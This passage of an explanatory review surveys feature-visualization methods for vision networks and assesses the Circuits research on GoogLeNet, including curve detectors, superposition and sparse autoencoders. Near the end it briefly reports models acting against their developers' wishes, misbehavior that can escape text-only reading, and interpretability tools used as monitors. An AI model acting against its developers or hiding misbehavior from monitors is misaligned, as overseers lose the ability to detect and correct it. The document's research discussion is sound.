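The newer methods all try to make synthetic images more like photographs. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO, the newer method in the second covered-square experiment, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They had noticed that the 2017 method, when applied to a vision transformer, produced images with far more fine, high-frequency detail than photographs have.

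Like the 2017 method, MACO uses the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes each wave's magnitude at its average across ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases, so fine detail can move but cannot grow stronger. Fel and colleagues chose to vary only the phases because people recognize objects mainly from phase.

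They tested MACO on 500 class images for each of three networks. Its images were closer to photographs of the intended class than those from the 2017 method. Other classifiers recognized 48% to 97% of MACO's images, depending on the pair of networks, compared with 20% to 64% for the 2017 method. One measure resembles the sanity check because it uses the distance between synthetic images and photographs in a network's intermediate layers, but the main paper doesn't report the sanity check itself.

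The average photograph supplies half of the description of a MACO image, but it is a weak prior because it contains no objects. It still prevents MACO from showing an unnaturally strong fine texture at full strength, even if a unit responds to one. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing such a response may require images that depart from the natural spectrum, and that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain anything. When they removed MACO's random crops, noise and transparency mask, the target unit's activation more than doubled, but the images became less like photographs.

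A later use of MACO suggests that natural frequencies are not enough to make an image faithful. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to make one image for the six units that contributed most to a prediction, then checked whether the network gave that image the same label as the original photograph. The labels matched in 92% of cases for ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. The transformer's figure rose to 99% when they replaced its units with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The transformer's low score apparently came more from the choice of units than from the way MACO drew them.

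### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* goes further and gives up maximizing the unit. Its developers collect 50 reference photographs, either random members of a class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most. The program then adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. For each channel, it sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest, does the same for the photographs, averages the photographs' sorted lists, and reduces

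mean over k of (z₍ₖ₎ − r₍ₖ₎)²

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th value for the synthetic image and r₍ₖ₎ is the k-th value in the averaged list. Sorting discards where in the picture each activation occurs. An image that repeats one eye fifty times has too many high values in the "eye" channel, so the program corrects it. For hidden units, the program also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the unit under study, to keep out background such as grass.

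ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29% for MACO. CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, recognized 67% of VITAL's images, close to its 69% for real photographs. In a covered-square test with 42 people and nine hidden units, participants were right in 95% of cases with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with images that the paper attributes to the 2017 method. The test did not include dataset examples.

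The baselines may be weak. In a separate test of 90 hidden units, the MACO and 2017-style images activated their units less than the best photographs did, although both methods aim for high activation. Borowski and colleagues had obtained activations about ten times those of photographs with the original settings, though in GoogLeNet. *VITAL*'s 2017-style images used MACO's transformations instead of the Distill recipe, which may explain part of the difference.

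An experiment in the appendix gives the clearest evidence of how much the prior contributes. The developers added 5, 10 and then 20 unrelated photographs to the references for each class. The share of images that CLIP recognized fell from 67% to 61%, 56% and 47%, while ResNet-50 still assigned more than 99% to the right class. The images' appearance therefore changed with the photographs supplied, but the network's own classification barely reflected this. A VITAL image shows how the network represents a chosen set of photographs. If those photographs share an irrelevant background, the image may include it. Feature visualization was supposed to remove this ambiguity. Weighting by contribution addresses the problem, but makes the result depend on how well the weighting method works.

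VITAL's developers did not run the sanity check. The method's images would probably do well on it, because the program directly makes their activations in several layers resemble those of photographs. For the same reason, a good score would be weak evidence that the images explain anything.

### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that its developers did put through the check. The search starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximizes

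f(x) − λ · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where f is the target unit's activation, h is the set of activations in an early layer, and λ controls how closely the image must keep to the original. The program applies the same random crops and noise to both pictures at each step. The result exaggerates whatever in the photograph drives the unit.

For 50 classes in GoogLeNet, these images correlated with photographs of their class more strongly than the photographs correlated with one another. The method builds in much of this similarity by starting from a photograph and penalizing departures from it, although the researchers excluded each image's correlation with its own starting photograph. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the images drifted back toward ordinary feature visualizations, so the penalty matters as well as the starting point.

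The method also answers the narrower question of why a unit responds to a particular photograph, but it can mislead there too. When the researchers exaggerated "school bus" in a picture of an iguana, bus-like patterns appeared, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. They therefore mask the parts of the picture that an attribution method marks as unimportant.

In an experiment with just under 300 people, participants chose which of two similar image patches activated a hidden unit. They were right 58% of the time with accentuated images, 56% with a dataset example and 50% with no explanation. Even the small lead over dataset examples came under conditions that favored accentuated images, because the researchers had deliberately chosen cases where the dataset example was unlike the image being explained.

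### Sampling from a model of natural images

The strongest prior appears in Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a single best image is a poor summary of a unit, because the most extreme input is rarely a typical one. They look instead for a whole distribution of images q that stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images p while reaching a required average activation. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

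q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where s(x) is the activation and β sets the strength of its influence. With β = 0, the method produces ordinary natural images. As β grows, images that activate the unit become more likely, but there is no cutoff below which an image is excluded.

Zhou and colleagues draw samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. They nudge each step in the direction that raises the activation. They applied this method to features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer of the vision model DINOv3. For 100 features, with activations at comparable levels, their images scored higher than MACO's on two automatic measures of image quality. Four people and two AI models also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning. The human ratings averaged 2.9 for the diffusion images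 and 1.9 for MACO's.

These ratings don't show that the meaning people saw is what the feature detects. The raters didn't have to predict how the feature would respond to a new picture, and the main paper does not report the sanity check. A diffusion model is a learned prior of the kind the 2017 article warned about, and it can add a complete, plausible object around whatever small pattern raises the activation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favor natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

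## The circuits research that relied on the images, and how its assumptions held up

A group of OpenAI researchers that included Olah and Schubert wanted to reverse-engineer GoogLeNet completely, by finding out what each unit detects and how the weights build that unit from units in earlier layers. They published their results in Distill from March 2020 as a series called the Circuits thread. Synthetic images were one of the tools they used routinely, so if the images mislead, some of this research may be wrong too.

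### The tools and what became of them

Google Research announced Lucid, the open-source library that came out of the 2017 code, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucid's documentation describes it as research code maintained by volunteers. It does not support TensorFlow 2, the newer version of the framework it runs on. The open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms lists the project as archived, with its last code change in February 2023.

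Researchers who work in PyTorch, a rival framework, can use a port called Lucent. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found that Lucent's copy of GoogLeNet handled one normalization step slightly differently from the original. This changed the network's behavior significantly, and Gorton submitted a fix.

In April 2020 OpenAI used Lucid to build Microscope, a website with synthetic images for every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine well-known vision models (the announcement gives both numbers). InfoQ (2020) reported that the site also included photographs that strongly activate each unit. Making all these images can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, which many researchers could not afford.

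Microscope gave every unit its own link so that other people could check claims about it. OpenAI's example is the claim that unit 447 in mixed4c is a car detector built from a wheel detector and a window detector in the previous layer. At first, visitors could see whether the three units looked like detectors of cars, wheels and windows, but the site did not show the weights that connect them.

Distill's editors put the journal on hiatus on July 2, 2021, although existing series could continue. The volunteers who ran it were burned out, and they no longer believed a journal was the best way to support this kind of article. They also mentioned criticism that Distill published too many articles by its own editors, a group that included Olah. The hiatus was supposed to last a year but is now indefinite, according to Distill's home page.

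### Three claims about networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the series with three claims that they called deliberately speculative:

- Features are the basic units of a network, and people can understand them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, which is often just a single unit.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too.
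- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Olah and his co-authors took the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the one about how cells form was badly wrong. Olah's group thought it useful to state a strong version of a belief even if it might also turn out to be wrong.

Olah and colleagues also proposed that researchers study a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making claims that an experiment could refute. Someone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict what will change if its weights change. Many researchers instead judge an interpretability method by a benchmark or by how well it helps users. The poor human scores in the two-photograph task show how little a person learns from synthetic images alone. They do not directly refute the circuits research, because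 a claim about a circuit can also rest on other evidence.

### Curve detectors as the test case

That other evidence is most complete for the curve detectors, a family of ten units in mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, expected to spend a week on them and spent months. The Circuits researchers offered seven kinds of evidence:

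| Evidence | What the researchers did | If synthetic images were discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | Optimized images for the units, with and without a diversity term, and always got curves | Lost |
| Dataset examples | Compared photographs across the whole range of activation | Stands |
| Drawn stimuli | Drew curves and angles and varied their shape, orientation and color | Stands |
| Tuning curves | Rotated photographs until one unit stopped responding and the next one started | Stands |
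| Weights from earlier layers | Read off how line and simple curve units produce the detectors | Stands if other evidence identifies the earlier units |
| Use in later layers | Found that units for circles, spirals and 3D shapes draw on the detectors | Stands if other evidence identifies the later units |
| Hand-written replacement | Set the weights of new curve units by hand and compared their responses | Stands |

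*Curve Detectors* rests its claim about causes mainly on synthetic images. The drawn stimuli are better evidence for it, because the experimenter controls everything in the picture and can change the curve alone. The best drawn curves raised activation as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations.

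The work with photographs depends on synthetic images more than it first appears. Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation or unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated unit 379. Strong activations nearly always came from curves. But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak activations came from images he had not labeled as curves. When the researchers weighted each activation level by its size and how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

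The researchers attribute much of the remaining 45% to labeling errors and noise. To support this, they identified which units in the previous layer had caused an activation and generated a synthetic image for that combination. These images revealed subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. But many of the earlier units are themselves line and curve detectors, so an image optimized for them may contain curves even when the photograph has no clear one. Without these images, the evidence is good that curves activate the unit, but weaker that almost nothing else does.

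Few other units received this much attention. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families such as "fur detectors" and "boundary detectors". They relied on synthetic images, dataset examples and connections to neighboring layers, and spent only a few minutes on many of the units. *Zoom In* calls a synthetic image together with dataset examples "already quite a strong argument" that a unit in a later layer detects dogs' heads from any angle.

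Geirhos and colleagues call visualization methods "the foundation of our knowledge" about how networks work internally. That overstates their role in research on curve detectors but is closer to the truth for most other units.

In the overview, Olah, who drafted the text, also compares a synthetic image to a variable name in a computer program. It replaces an arbitrary number with something easier to remember, and he does not claim that it captures all of a unit's behavior. That is a much weaker claim than the 2017 article's claim about prediction. A misleading name can still cause mistakes, particularly when researchers read the weights between two units they know only by name.

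### Whether single units are the right parts

*Zoom In* described polysemantic units as the main difficulty for its claim about features. One example is unit 55 in mixed4e, the cat, fox and car unit from the 2017 article. Such units make circuits hard to read. If two units with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and his co-authors used synthetic images to rule out the possibility that unit 55 detects a hidden property shared by cats and cars. The images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The case that the unit is polysemantic therefore depends heavily on those images.

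The circuits researchers found a possible reason for polysemantic units in a circuit for cars. One unit in mixed4c detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads this feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues developed the idea further in 2022 in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

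A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If a picture contains only feature 1, the layer holds (1, 0). A later layer can measure each feature by multiplying these coordinates by the matching coordinates of the feature's direction and adding the results, which gives 1 for feature 1 and −½ for the other two. Networks like GoogLeNet replace negative values with zero, which gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. But if features 1 and 2 are both present, the layer holds (½, √3/2) and the reading for each falls to ½. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs.

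If a network does this, researchers have to find the directions before they can study the features. Gorton tried to do so for GoogLeNet's first five layers with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate approximation but penalizes the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at once. For mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as inputs.

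Gorton then repeated the experiment with drawn curves. The ten curve detectors cover orientations unevenly, and *Curve Detectors* had reported two large gaps. Some of the autoencoder's features matched the known detectors, and others filled several of the gaps, so the network represents curves in those orientations without dedicating a single unit to them. This result doesn't depend on synthetic images, although Gorton used them alongside photographs to interpret other features.

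The autoencoder also split some units with mixed responses into separate features. Unit 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a fault of the autoencoder. Its maximum activation fell when the penalty on activity was stronger, while the activations of the two ordinary detectors rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

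Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents examples instead of a systematic survey. The main autoencoder for mixed3b also covered only one of the layer's parallel branches. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so the paper's autoencoders must have captured the features incompletely. The results support the broader version of the claim about features, that a feature is a direction, and count against treating each unit as one feature.

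Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since drawn a different conclusion. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for GoogLeNet's confusing units. He attributes them mostly to flaws in the network's architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. The researchers had found almost no easily interpretable units in GoogLeNet's last layer. Cammarata reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret.

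Cammarata describes this as a working hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with the human experiments, where none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. But the measures differ, since participants in those experiments matched photographs for units throughout each network, while his figure is for one layer of a modified network. If he is right, single units may be better building blocks than the 2017 article or *Zoom In* suggested, and researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to find features in such networks.

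### Whether people can read the weights

The curve detectors also provide the clearest evidence that weights form understandable circuits. The weights from an earlier curve unit to a later one with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with the positive values arranged along a curve. The later unit responds when the earlier one detects a small piece of curve at each point of that arc. Earlier units with the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they reduce the later unit's response.

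In this account, *Zoom In* combines two successive operations into a single set of weights and ignores a nonlinear step between them. The paper also acknowledges many smaller weights whose role is unclear.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the main weights are enough by building artificial curve units by hand from their understanding of the algorithm. These units responded approximately like the originals to drawn curves of many radii and orientations, so the algorithm is sufficient for most of the behavior that the drawings test. This is weaker evidence about photographs, where the small weights might matter more.

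Gorton later used the corrected copy of the network and found the same pattern of responses in the original curve units. This confirms how the units behave but not how the weights produce that behavior.

There is less evidence for more complex circuits. *Zoom In* traces a circuit for dogs' heads across four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. The two inhibit each other before feeding into units that respond to heads facing either way. The researchers inferred this from the weights and planned to test it by editing them. Until someone does, the account depends on every unit in the circuit being labeled correctly.

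Flovik (2025) did edit weights in *SALVE*, but in a different network. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the last stage of a ResNet-18 classifier and found a feature for churches. After he weakened the classifier's weights along that feature, the network could hardly recognize churches, while its accuracy on other classes changed little. This shows that the feature matters to the network's decisions, but the experiment covers only the final step before the answer, so it does not test whether people can follow a circuit through many layers.

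### Whether the same features recur

The claim that features recur across networks had the least support at first, and Olah and his co-authors called their own evidence "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

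Curve detectors in many networks also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and nobody has a settled explanation for this. *Curve Detectors* cites weak evidence for something similar in a macaque's visual cortex, where an optimization process much like feature visualization produced a circle with lines pointing outward. A shared quirk is better evidence of recurrence than a shared preference for curves, since detecting curves is probably useful for any network that recognizes objects.

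*Zoom In* explains why high correlations between units in different networks would not show that the networks had learned the same features. For example, a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector respond to many of the same photographs. Researchers would need to characterize a feature carefully in several networks, then show that the same pattern of weights produces it in each.

Gorton's results suggest that a network can represent a curve orientation without a unit dedicated to it. If so, comparing networks by their single units could miss features they share.

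GoogLeNet may also be an unusual network to generalize from. Olah and his co-authors found that edge and color detectors in its first layer were messier than in the other networks they examined. They suspected that the early layers were poorly trained, because GoogLeNet predates methods that later made deep networks easier to train. Cammarata makes a similar argument about the last layer. The evidence for recurrence is therefore reasonable for simple features in early layers but slight for whole circuits and the complex features of later layers.

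### Full explanation as a goal

The goal of explaining a whole network later moved from image classifiers to language models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. *Zoom In* had proposed something close to this for GoogLeNet. In the year before the update, the team shifted toward work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

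Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but also gives other reasons for moving away from reverse-engineering. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehavior. The team also has to investigate incidents in which models acted against their developers' wishes. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic already uses them as the basis for monitors, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

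These decisions are evidence about how hard it is to explain a large language model completely and what its developers need most urgently, not about synthetic images. The 2017 method changes pixels in tiny steps, which has no direct equivalent for words, and the teams' reasons would be the same even if the images were perfectly reliable. Cammarata, who still thinks the original goal is realistic, bases his optimism on how clear the networks' own units are.

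Researchers who study vision models also still make synthetic images, usually alongside other evidence. Flovik's image for a "golf ball" feature showed round objects with a dimpled texture. He then checked which regions of real photographs activated the feature, and edited the classifier's weights to test the features' effect on it.
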